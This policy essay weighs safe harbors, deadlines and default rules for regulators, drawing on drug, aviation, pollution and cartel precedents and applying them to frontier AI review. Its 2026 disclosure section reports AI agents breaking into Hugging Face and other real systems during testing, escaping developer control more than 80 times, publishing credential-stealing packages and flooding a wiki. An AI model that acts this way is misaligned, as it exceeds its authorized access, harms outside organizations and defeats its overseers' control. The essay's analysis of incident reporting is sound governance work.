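Defenders of conditional approval point first to the drugs that worked, including early HIV treatments, Gleevec for a form of leukemia, and Keytruda. The FDA approved Keytruda conditionally for advanced melanoma in 2014 and fully a year later. Its maker, Merck, says the conditional route brought it to patients about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each, though the gains were surely uneven.

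Defenders also expect some drugs to fail. They argue that if every conditional approval turned out well, regulators would probably be waiting for more evidence than they needed while patients with fatal diseases died. On this view, a withdrawal rate of about a fifth is acceptable if the withdrawals are prompt. Jeff Allen, who heads Friends of Cancer Research, called the FDA's version "quite a successful program" in Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty*.

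Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed companies, insurers, patient groups and experts, who mostly agreed with this view of the bargain. The interviewees were also wary of instead approving drugs on evidence of safety alone, because insurers might not pay for them and firms would have little reason to prove that the drugs worked.

This defense depends on firms delivering the evidence, so it is compatible with strict deadlines for confirmatory studies. The drugs that helped cancer patients most were also confirmed the fastest, so their makers would rarely have missed such deadlines. Firms with drugs for very rare diseases have the strongest case for more time, since they may need years to find enough patients.

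## Do safe harbors make firms more candid?

Firms report violations when a regulator promises leniency, but many of these violations are minor, and officials might have discovered some of them anyway. The best evidence that leniency can expose serious hidden wrongdoing comes from price-fixing, where a company has to confess before its partners do to qualify. No study has measured candor in AI reporting.

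The table gives the terms of four American programs. The aviation, pollution and price-fixing programs limit penalties, while the FDA's program for medical devices limited what the public could see. The aviation terms come from *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for pilots and others.

| Program | Promise | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
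| Aviation Safety Reporting Program, since 1975 | No fine or license suspension, though the FAA may still record a violation | The person reported to NASA within 10 days; the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence; the FAA has found no other violation in five years |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Audit Policy, since 1995 | No penalty for the seriousness of the violation, or 75 percent off if the firm found it without a systematic audit; no recommendation to prosecute the firm | The firm reports within 21 days of discovery, before inspectors, a lawsuit or a whistleblower exposes the violation, and fixes it, usually within 60 days; no repeat violations or serious harm; the EPA can still recover what the firm saved |
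| Justice Department corporate leniency, in its current form since 1993 | No criminal charges for the company or, if it confesses before an investigation starts, for staff who cooperate | Only the first company to qualify; it must stop, confess fully, cooperate and compensate victims where possible; ringleaders do not qualify |
| FDA alternative summary reporting, until 2019 | Device makers could send periodic summaries instead of a public report on each event | Only for problems the FDA already understood; makers still had to report deaths and unusual events individually |

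### Pilots

In 1975 the FAA promised to limit penalties for people who reported safety problems. Less than four months later it asked NASA to collect the reports, because it thought more people would come forward if NASA kept their names from the FAA.

A pilot who makes a mistake, such as straying from an assigned altitude, can report it to NASA. NASA stamps the date on the strip that carries the pilot's name, mails it back as proof that the pilot filed a report, and keeps no copy. It also removes details from the report that could identify anyone. The FAA may not ask for the report or use it to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, perhaps from an air traffic controller, it can still record a violation, but the pilot can produce the strip and avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover accidents and crimes, which NASA refers to other agencies with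 the names attached.

The arrangement deals with the commitment problem better than a promise alone could, because FAA officials never learn who sent a report and so cannot use it against the pilot. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

NASA has received well over a million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. People trust the system enough to use it, but the number of reports is a poor measure of candor. Pilots gain most from immunity when they suspect that a controller noticed their mistake, because a mistake nobody saw was unlikely to be penalized anyway. The total also depends on how many flights there are and how easy it is to file. It includes reports that airlines' own safety programs pass on (NASA 2021), so it could rise without any pilot becoming more open.

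The figures also cannot show how much the immunity matters. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, asked whether immunity was the "vital provision." This is hard to answer because the FAA introduced immunity and NASA's confidential handling within months of each other, and because people might report simply to prevent an accident.

The aviation program can improve safety even if many mistakes go unreported, because a handful of reports about one confusing approach to an airport may be enough to get it changed. But the program protects individuals, who risk their own licenses. An AI company that reports a fault also has to think about investors, customers and lawsuits, and the program offers no protection from these.

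### Polluters

The EPA's audit policy is closer to what an AI regulator might offer, because it applies to companies. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that firms disclosed under the policy with those that the agency found through its usual enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, often a failure to file a report or keep a record.

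This could mean that firms disclose paperwork errors and conceal serious pollution, or that firms that audit themselves have little serious pollution to disclose. The policy also excludes violations that cause serious harm, which skews the comparison. And some paperwork matters, because firefighters need to know which chemicals a factory stores. The study is good evidence that the policy produced few dramatic disclosures, but it cannot show what firms withheld.

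*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if a state statute gave them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The immunity result is some of the most direct evidence that protection increases disclosure. The study also suggests that protection works best alongside a regulator that firms fear. However, states with immunity laws may differ in other ways, and a facility that has just been inspected may have learned about more of its own violations.

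Disclosure also brought a benefit that the policy did not promise. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterward. The benefit was larger for facilities with poor compliance records. A firm could therefore disclose a minor violation to reduce the chance that inspectors would find a serious one.

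Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether that was happening. They too found that regulators shifted their attention away from firms that disclosed. But those firms went on to comply better and pollute less, which suggests that regulators were generally right to relax. The finding on pollution is more persuasive than the one on compliance, because fewer inspections would lead to fewer recorded violations even if nothing improved.

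These results are compatible with Pfaff and Sanchirico's. A firm that reports a missing form may have started to check its operations carefully, so a regulator can still learn something useful about the firm from a minor disclosure. The AI equivalent might be a developer that reports many small test failures. The EPA evidence suggests that officials should treat such reports as a mildly good sign but keep inspecting, since some firms could be exploiting the system.

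### Price-fixers

The Justice Department has offered leniency since 1978 to companies that confess to fixing prices with competitors, but at first it kept so much discretion that only about one company a year applied. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, if it met the published conditions. Department officials have said that applications then rose to more than one a month.

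Confessions could rise because the department had become better at catching cartels or because more cartels existed. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) used the timing of discoveries to separate these explanations. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump as soon as the policy starts. If it also discourages companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find.

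Suppose there are 100 cartels and the government normally finds 10 percent of them a year. If leniency raises the rate to 16 percent, the government finds 16 in the first year. If the number of cartels later falls to 45, it finds about 7 a year, fewer than the 10 it found before leniency, even though it is more likely to catch each one.

Miller examined all the Justice Department's cartel cases over a twenty-year span that included the 1993 change, and found this pattern. He estimates that leniency raised the detection rate by 62 percent and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59 percent. These figures depend on his model of how cartels behave, because undetected cartels can't be counted. The policy changed everywhere at once, so he had no comparison group, and larger fines in the same period could explain some of the change.

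This is stronger evidence of candor than a count of reports, because a cartel's members are trying to hide what they did. But the policy works largely by making them distrust one another. Only the first company to confess qualifies, so each has a reason to confess before the others. An AI developer that discovers a fault in its own model usually has no accomplices who might report it. The closest substitutes are employees, outside testers and organizations that the model has harmed, and a developer would have more reason to use a safe harbor if they could also go to the regulator.

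The 1993 change also supports the case for binding the regulator. The department had offered leniency for fifteen years, but it became popular only when companies could predict whether they would get it. The new policy was also more generous, so predictability may not fully explain its popularity.

### Device makers

A regulator can also encourage reporting by promising less publicity, but the public may then see less of what firms report. The FDA normally requires makers of medical devices to report malfunctions and injuries, and enters the reports in a public database. Under alternative summary reporting, it let some makers send periodic lists of well-understood problems instead, and these lists did not appear in the database.

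Jewett's *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices*, a 2019 Kaiser Health News investigation, found that device makers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 in summaries kept out of the FDA's public database. In 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of surgical stapler problems, while the summaries listed nearly 10,000 stapler malfunctions. The FDA ended the summary program in 2019 and released millions of the old reports. A newer program still lets makers summarize malfunctions, but those summaries are public.

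Makers had reported these problems to the regulator at its request. But surgeons choosing a stapler could not see the reports, and neither could outside researchers who might have noticed a pattern that the agency missed. NASA, by contrast, publishes its findings from aviation reports after removing the names.

California's AI law is closer to the old device program. The public gets only annual totals of the incidents that developers report, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research organization LawAI. LawAI adds that the law does not let the state share the reports with other developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI recommends publishing anonymous findings and sending those developers confidential alerts. Anonymity will be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers that an expert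 could often guess which one had the problem.

### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. They had no safe harbor, so their disclosures show what companies will volunteer without one.

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had caught an intrusion by an AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and that it had been testing them with some safeguards turned off.

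How much credit OpenAI deserves for candor depends partly on how it found out about the incident. The company wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claimed that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it. Both accounts could be true if staff noticed something odd without understanding it. Either way, the victim had already gone to the authorities, so investigators might well have traced the activity to OpenAI without its admission.

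Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candor. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organizations' systems. It contacted the organizations on July 27, and two had not noticed anything, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Three days later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which encouraged other labs to search their records too.

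Anthropic could probably have kept at least two of the three cases quiet. Another company's disclosure prompted it to look, not a promise from a regulator. Government testers also reported a failure of their own. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute disclosed on August 4 that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

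OpenAI's record on disclosure after July was mixed. In early September, outside researchers reported that its agents had written thousands of posts on a little-used German website. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of concerning behavior from the previous six months.

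### Which protections applied?

None of the laws in force limited penalties for a developer that disclosed an incident, and it was unclear whether they required disclosure. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined California's definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might have met some parts of that test, but it is doubtful that it met all of them. The state's confidentiality rules cover only reports that a developer files under the law, so they could not have protected a public announcement.

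LawAI found that OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, although its duty to do so was uncertain there too. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical damage. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act also may not apply to models that a company uses only internally, and the main model involved in the attack was internal.

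The EU's code of practice gives companies a small protection: reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. The AI Office can still investigate or fine the company for what the report describes. The protection also does not cover every embarrassing event. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code sets reporting deadlines, but not for events like the one on the German website.

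These gaps seem to have affected what companies reported. LawAI says OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June break-in at an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty to report may partly explain this.

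Companies also had a reason to be careful about what they put in writing. Breaking into computers is a crime under American law, and LawAI sees a plausible argument that the law covers these incidents, although courts would have to settle hard questions about a company's intent. LawAI wants prosecutors to test the argument, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to describe an incident briefly or not at all.

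### What happened to the companies that disclosed?

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced a bill that would let federal officials shut down powerful AI systems in an emergency, and cited the attack as a reason. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a warning that rules discouraging voluntary reporting could leave government and industry knowing less about new kinds of failure.

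California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and announced a subpoena in early October. By then the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, seeking civil penalties and an injunction. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. It says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

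California's claims against OpenAI are allegations, and companies often negotiate over how much a subpoena covers. OpenAI objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, while reporting remained almost entirely voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The lawsuit partly supports this warning, but it does not clearly show a state punishing candor. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so California would probably have investigated even if OpenAI had said nothing more. The state is suing over OpenAI's safeguards, its public claims about them, and information it allegedly withheld.

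The state's complaint could still make other companies more guarded, because its introduction says OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Companies may conclude that whatever they tell investigators can appear in a complaint, but they may also notice that OpenAI's alleged silence became part of the case against it.

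The figure of 80 also suggests that official pressure uncovered more than voluntary disclosure did, since OpenAI had published six reports in September. The two numbers may not be comparable, because a loss of control during a test could be trivial and the six reports covered other kinds of behavior. Still, the pattern resembles Short and Toffel's finding that polluters were more likely to disclose violations after regulators had visited them.

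### Would a safe harbor have helped?

The existing American programs would probably not have protected OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident. The FAA's immunity excludes crimes and accidents. The EPA's penalty discount excludes serious harm and requires the firm to report before someone else exposes the violation. Anthropic would have had a better claim under the EPA's terms, since it found its cases by auditing its own records and contacted the organizations within days. A regulator might still have decided that breaking into a real organization's database was too serious to forgive.

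A similar program for AI would therefore mostly cover near misses, such as an agent escaping its test environment but doing no damage outside. That could still be valuable, because near misses are the incidents that outsiders are least likely to discover. LawAI suggests that the AI Office consider an aviation-style safe harbor for reporting, or at least state that it will treat companies as acting in good faith if they report all their incidents.

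Regulators could also reward companies with information instead of leniency. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute safety information should receive what others contribute. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI described its own failure, which suggests that such information is useful. But OpenAI had published that description, so Anthropic did not have to offer anything in return. The reward would be greater for details that companies do not make public, such as exactly how a containment system failed.

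Regulators would also have to stop companies from avoiding bad news by not looking for it. LawAI points out that large developers in California choose how thoroughly to assess the risks of using their models internally, so a developer can limit what the state learns by investigating less. It therefore wants developers to be required to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The EPA's policy addresses the same problem by giving its largest discount to firms that find violations through systematic audits.

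### Measuring candor in AI reporting

The 2026 disclosures are a handful of cases, and researchers cannot tell from them how many incidents companies kept to themselves. Better monitoring alone could raise a count of reports, as it could NASA's totals.

A better measure would compare what a company reports with what outsiders find independently. Suppose researchers find 20 incidents at one developer, which had already reported 5 of them to the regulator. If the researchers were equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents, the developer had reported about a quarter of the total. If it had filed 30 reports in all, there were probably around 120 incidents.

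The assumption would rarely hold exactly. Outsiders tend to find incidents that leave public traces, such as thousands of posts on a website, and a company may be more likely to report those because it expects someone to notice. The estimate would then make the company look more candid than it was. Outside auditors with access to a company's internal logs could instead check a random sample of test runs for incidents and see whether the company had reported them.

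To isolate the effect of a safe harbor, researchers would also need a comparison, such as how reporting rates change in a jurisdiction that adopts one and in those that do not. Short and Toffel could make such a comparison because of differences between states, and they had thousands of facilities to study. A study of AI companies would have much less to compare, because there are so few frontier developers and most of them operate in every major market.

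## What happens when the regulator breaks its promise?

A regulator's promise is more than a statement of intent if breaking it has a consequence that officials cannot waive. The developer might gain the right to proceed without the regulator's answer, or a court might order the regulator to decide or award the developer money. A developer deciding whether to hand over damaging test results would want to know which of these remedies, if any, it could count on.

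A default rule is the quickest remedy because it takes effect without a lawsuit. In the United States, drug trials and mergers can go ahead when the review period ends, but new chemicals have to wait for the regulator's decision.

### Drug trials and mergers go ahead

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA an application describing the drug and the trial. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, even if reviewers have not responded, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops a trial (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations).

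FDA reviewers can impose a hold only on listed grounds, such as an unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators or too little information to judge the danger. In later-stage trials, they can also impose one if the study's design clearly cannot achieve its aims. The FDA will try to settle the problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It must briefly explain a hold when it imposes one and give full written reasons within 30 days, and the company can ask for reconsideration.

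Once the FDA places a trial on hold, its silence no longer allows the trial to proceed. The agency has 30 days to reply after the company has answered every objection, but if the reply is late, the trial still cannot proceed until the agency lifts the hold.

Companies wanted more protection when the FDA revised these rules in 1987, and one commenter proposed that most holds not take effect until the company had used up its appeals. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its procedures had to suit a process that gave reviewers little time to decide. A regulator that loses control of a product on day 31 has good reason to insist that holds take effect before appeals are heard.

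Mergers also go ahead by default. The waiting period ends automatically on the thirtieth day, and the companies receive no formal notice of clearance, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*. The agencies can extend the wait by sending a second request for information. The companies must then substantially comply with it and usually wait another 30 days. To block the deal, the government must get a court order, according to the Federal Trade Commission's guide to the process.

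In 2021 the agencies were receiving about 300 merger filings a month, according to National Law Review's *FTC Under Pressure*, and the FTC could not investigate every deal in time. It began sending letters warning that its investigation was still open and that companies that closed their deals did so "at their own risk," in the FTC's words. It did not try to stop them from closing.

The letters did not change the law. The agencies have always been able to challenge a merger at any time after it closes, according to White & Case's *Federal Trade Commission's Pre-Consummation Warning Letters Signal New Risk*. When the waiting period ends, the companies may close the deal, but they gain no immunity. Later challenges had been extremely rare, however, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Now Sending Warning Letters When It Does Not Finish Merger Reviews* (2021), so the end of the period was still valuable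 to the companies.

Companies sometimes voluntarily give the agencies more time by withdrawing their filing and submitting it again, which extends the review from 30 days to 60. They do this because a second request would cost them far more. An AI developer might similarly agree to a longer review even if the law allowed it to release its model, especially if the regulator could impose something worse.

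### New chemicals wait

Before 2016, the EPA could let a new industrial chemical go to market by dropping it from review, and it did so for about 80 percent of submissions, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Congress then changed the law so that nobody may manufacture a new chemical until the agency has formally judged its risk. The EPA estimates that the change increased its workload about fivefold.

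Under the amended Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA has 90 days to decide and can add up to 90 more for good cause. It must publish its reasons for an extension, and a company can challenge them in court. If the agency still misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company has to keep waiting for the decision.

The EPA usually misses the deadline. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that from 2017 through 2022 the EPA typically finished less than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days. The National Law Review, citing the same audit, reported that between 53 and 90 percent of the 1,163 reviews completed in that period took at least 181 days, longer than the law allows even with a full extension.

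On May 28, 2026, 416 of the 453 chemicals under EPA review were past the 90-day deadline, and 307 had been waiting for more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). The council represents manufacturers and has an interest in making the agency look slow. But the EPA is not responsible for every delay. In April 2025, 136 of its 427 pending notices were waiting for companies to send information or sign an order.

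Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that a wider count of pending submissions fell from 584 in January 2026 to 571 on June 1. At that pace the EPA would need about 18 years to clear them all, although some will always be pending.

The refund does little to hurry the EPA. The standard fee is $37,000, or $6,480 for a small business, and the agency expected to refund only about 11 of 216 notices a year in full (about 5 percent), according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases Final TSCA Fees Rule*. Yet it had been missing its initial deadline more than 90 percent of the time. The low refund rate is probably partly because the EPA owes no refund if the company unduly delayed the review, as the National Law Review notes, and because companies can agree to suspend the review period. Refunds also take money from an office that needs more reviewers.

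The EPA rarely blocks a chemical. Between the 2016 amendments and April 2025, it completed 2,267 cases. It allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and companies withdrew another 466. It kept only 23 off the market, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders.

More than half of the EPA's decisions imposed restrictions, and some companies probably withdrew because they expected to lose. Under the old default, many of the restricted chemicals might have gone to market without conditions. A critic who concludes that hundreds of companies wait years for a review that stops almost nothing would be overlooking these effects.

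Long delays can also harm safety by favoring chemicals already on the market over new ones that may be safer, as GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* points out. The default does not relieve reviewers of pressure either. An official of the watchdog group PEER said that the EPA had only 36 scientists for the work and could not meet the 90-day deadline. The group accused managers of altering risk assessments to get chemicals to market (Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*).

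Companies may also stop applying. The EPA received 450 notices in fiscal year 2017 and 192 in 2024. The chemical industry blames uncertainty about review times, but other causes, such as companies having fewer new products to register, could also explain the drop.

### Thirty models and two review teams

Suppose developers submit 30 AI models a year to a regulator with two review teams. Each team takes a month to review a model, so together they finish 24 a year, leaving six unreviewed. If submissions arrive evenly, a model that arrives on the last day of the year will wait three months for a free team and then another month for its review. If nothing changes, the wait for a team will reach six months by the end of the second year.

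Suppose the regulator has also promised a decision within 30 days. The table shows what would happen under three different default rules.

| Default when the 30 days run out | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Release | About six models reach the public without a finished review | About six more do |
| Refusal, so no release without a decision | The regulator reviews every model, but the wait for a team grows to three months | The wait grows to six months |
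| One extension of up to 90 days, then release | The regulator meets every extended deadline by using longer and longer extensions | The extensions run out, and models start to reach the public without a finished review |

The extension hides the shortage for a year. At the end of that year, the regulator could truthfully report that it had met every extended deadline, even though developers were waiting four months for an answer it had promised in one.

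Under the release rule, more than six models could go unreviewed if developers submitted them in bunches, because reviewers who are idle in March cannot save that time for a rush in December. A developer with a worrying model might choose to submit it in a busy month. The regulator could limit the damage by skipping review of the six models that seemed least dangerous, but it would need a quick way to identify them.

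A third team would raise capacity to 36 reviews a year and clear the six leftover models by the end of the second year. The regulator could instead keep two teams and cut each review from about 30 days to 24, which would let it keep up with new submissions. A regulator facing a release rule would be tempted to do this because it would cost nothing, but the studies of drugs approved near their deadlines suggest that hurried reviewers might miss problems.

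A release default also does less harm when the regulator can undo a mistake. A drug trial exposes a limited number of people, and the FDA can stop it at any time. Officials could therefore tolerate that default more easily for a model that its developer can still shut down than for one that people can download.

Trump's June 2026 order does not say what happens after the government's 30 days of access, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out. A company that volunteered for the review therefore could not tell whether the government's silence on day 31 counted as approval.

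### Suing over a missed deadline

When an agency misses a legal deadline, a company waiting for its decision can ask a court to order one. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited these suits to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take. A judge could order the EPA to rule on a chemical by a certain date, but could not ordinarily tell it to approve the chemical.

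A company can lose in court even when the regulator has missed its deadline. In 1991 Barr Laboratories asked a federal appeals court in Washington to enforce a 180-day limit on the FDA's review of generic drug applications. The court accepted that the agency was breaking the law but refused to order faster decisions for Barr, because that would only have moved its applications ahead of other companies'. The same reasoning would apply to the six leftover models in the invented example, because ordering the regulator to review one of them next would make the other five wait longer.

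Drug companies cannot use this remedy to enforce the ten-month and six-month review goals under PDUFA. Congress did not write those times into the user fee law, so the FDA has no legal duty to meet them in any particular case. An older part of the drug law does give the agency 180 days to act on an application, but the agency and the company can agree on a longer period.

Companies may be reluctant to sue even when they have a good case, because the same officials will review their next product. Suing would be especially awkward for a frontier developer that expected to submit several models a year to one small office.

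The June order gives developers even less to take to court. It creates no enforceable rights, so on paper a developer cannot demand an answer. But the order also weakens the government's position. On paper, officials cannot require a developer to wait for an answer either, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop the administration from imposing mandatory licensing without a statute.

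### The First Amendment

If Congress required developers to get a license before releasing a model, the Constitution might oblige the government to set itself a deadline. Mark and Scher (2025) make this argument in *Governing AI R&D*. They support licensing and want it to survive a lawsuit.

American courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are government limits on speech that apply before anyone has spoken. Courts can allow one kind, a licensing scheme for speech, but according to Mark and Scher it needs four safeguards: officials must have clear standards for granting or refusing a license, they must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. Some of these rules come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them.

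These safeguards closely match the obligations that firms want from regulators. Merger law already has a version of all four, since the agencies publish their filing thresholds, work to deadlines and must persuade a judge to block a deal.

The safeguards apply only if releasing a model involves protected speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it does. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people write with it, but not its weights. In the 1990s, the creator of an encryption program persuaded a federal district court that source code could be speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. Since then, courts have usually upheld limits on software because of what it does, including limits on exporting nuclear reactor simulations and on sharing files for 3D-printed guns.

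Mark and Scher think the government could also avoid the four safeguards if its rules were content-neutral, meaning they did not depend on what the speech was about. It is uncertain whether rules requiring safety tests would qualify. The result of a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the subject of the model's answers, so a court might treat the test as a limit on content. The government would then have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary.

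Mark and Scher think it could succeed. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even with training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. By analogy, the government might not have to wait for an AI disaster before restricting a dangerous model.

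The 2026 review framework would have trouble meeting the four safeguards if a court applied them, because it has a classified threshold, no deadline for a decision and no stated right of appeal. But the court would first have to find that the government was restraining the developer, even though the developer had technically volunteered.

Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. A regulator might therefore promise prompt decisions under standards that are already out of date. They advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when, because due process rights can depend on those details.

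### When the regulator's own criteria are late

A regulator can also break a promise by failing to finish its criteria before firms have to meet them. This happened with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies were due to comply from August 2, 2026. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to write the technical standards by April 2025, but they did not finish in time. The Commission then missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems counted as high-risk.

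Without the standards, a company would still have had to obey the law, but it could not have earned the presumption of conformity by following them. It would have had to work out for itself what counted as adequate testing or human oversight, and risk a fine if regulators disagreed. The Act lets the Commission write substitute specifications when standards are late, but writing them also takes time.

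The Commission's November 2025 proposal included a default rule for this problem. The duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Without that confirmation, the duties would still start on fixed dates. In 2026 the EU's legislators kept only the fixed dates, which are December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028, for regulated products.

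Tying the duties to the standards would have protected firms better, because they would not have had to comply until the authorities had done their part. But it could also have rewarded delay, since company engineers sit on the committees that write the standards and their employers would have gained time if the work ran late. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but they could leave firms in the same position in 2027 if the standards are late again.

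The postponement also hurts the public, because people whose job applications go through AI software must wait sixteen more months for the Act's protections. Companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than their competitors and gained little from it. They may prepare more slowly for the next deadline, since firms now have reason to doubt the regulator's demands as well as its promises.

### When another part of government overrides the promise

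An agency can keep its promise and still be unable to protect a firm, because other officials have separate powers. CAISI, for example, is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. A promise from CAISI to finish its review by a certain day would not have prevented the department from imposing them. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has the same limit, since it suspends only the licensing division's powers.

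A legislature can solve part of this problem by writing the promise into a statute that covers several agencies, as Texas did with its AI sandbox. But the legislature can later change the statute, and a state cannot bind the federal government.

The Supreme Court considered how far the US government can bind itself in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, a federal regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, encouraged healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones. In return, it let the buyers count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill toward their capital requirements. In 1989 Congress passed a law that sharply restricted this treatment. The change left many buyers with too little capital, and regulators seized two of the three institutions that brought the case.

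The Court ruled by seven votes to two that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Courts do not assume that a government has given up its power to make law unless a contract says so unmistakably. Under the main opinion, the agreements left Congress free to change the capital rules, but the government had taken on the risk of such a change and had to pay for the buyers' losses.

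An AI agency might not be able to promise a developer that no one would ever block its model, but it could agree to pay the developer's costs if the government blocked the model for reasons outside their agreement. The agency would need legal authority to sign such a contract and money to honor it. The cost could also discourage officials from stopping a model that turned out to be dangerous, so the agreement would have to exclude models blocked on genuine safety grounds. Disputes over which grounds were genuine would probably end up in court.

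Compensation can also arrive very late. Glendale Federal, the only institution in the case that was not seized, won about $381 million, but an appeals court did not uphold that sum until 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the rules. A frontier model can fall behind its competitors within months, so a developer that lost a launch would probably benefit more from a decision within 30 days than from the prospect of damages.

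## What would a two-sided review of frontier AI models look like?

A two-sided review would require developers to submit their models for testing, and would require the government to answer by a known date, apply known criteria and give reasons. Several American proposals contain some of these requirements, but none contains them all, and Congress had not enacted any of the proposals by late November 2026. The proposals differ most on what should happen to a model while officials are still undecided.

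### What the proposals would require of the government

De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable in principle to review frontier models for security risks before release. She would judge a scheme by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out five things: which models it covers, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how to challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. She wants a public threshold for which models are screened and a maximum review period that ends in release.

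She objects that about 100 organizations had early access by August 2026 and that the government had not published how it chose them. A bank with early access can test a new model's hacking skills on its own systems and fix weaknesses before its competitors do. She would also make officials give a developer their evidence and reasoning in writing, with narrow redactions for national security, and allow an appeal to a different government authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. Developers could use the same figures to see how often reviews ran late.

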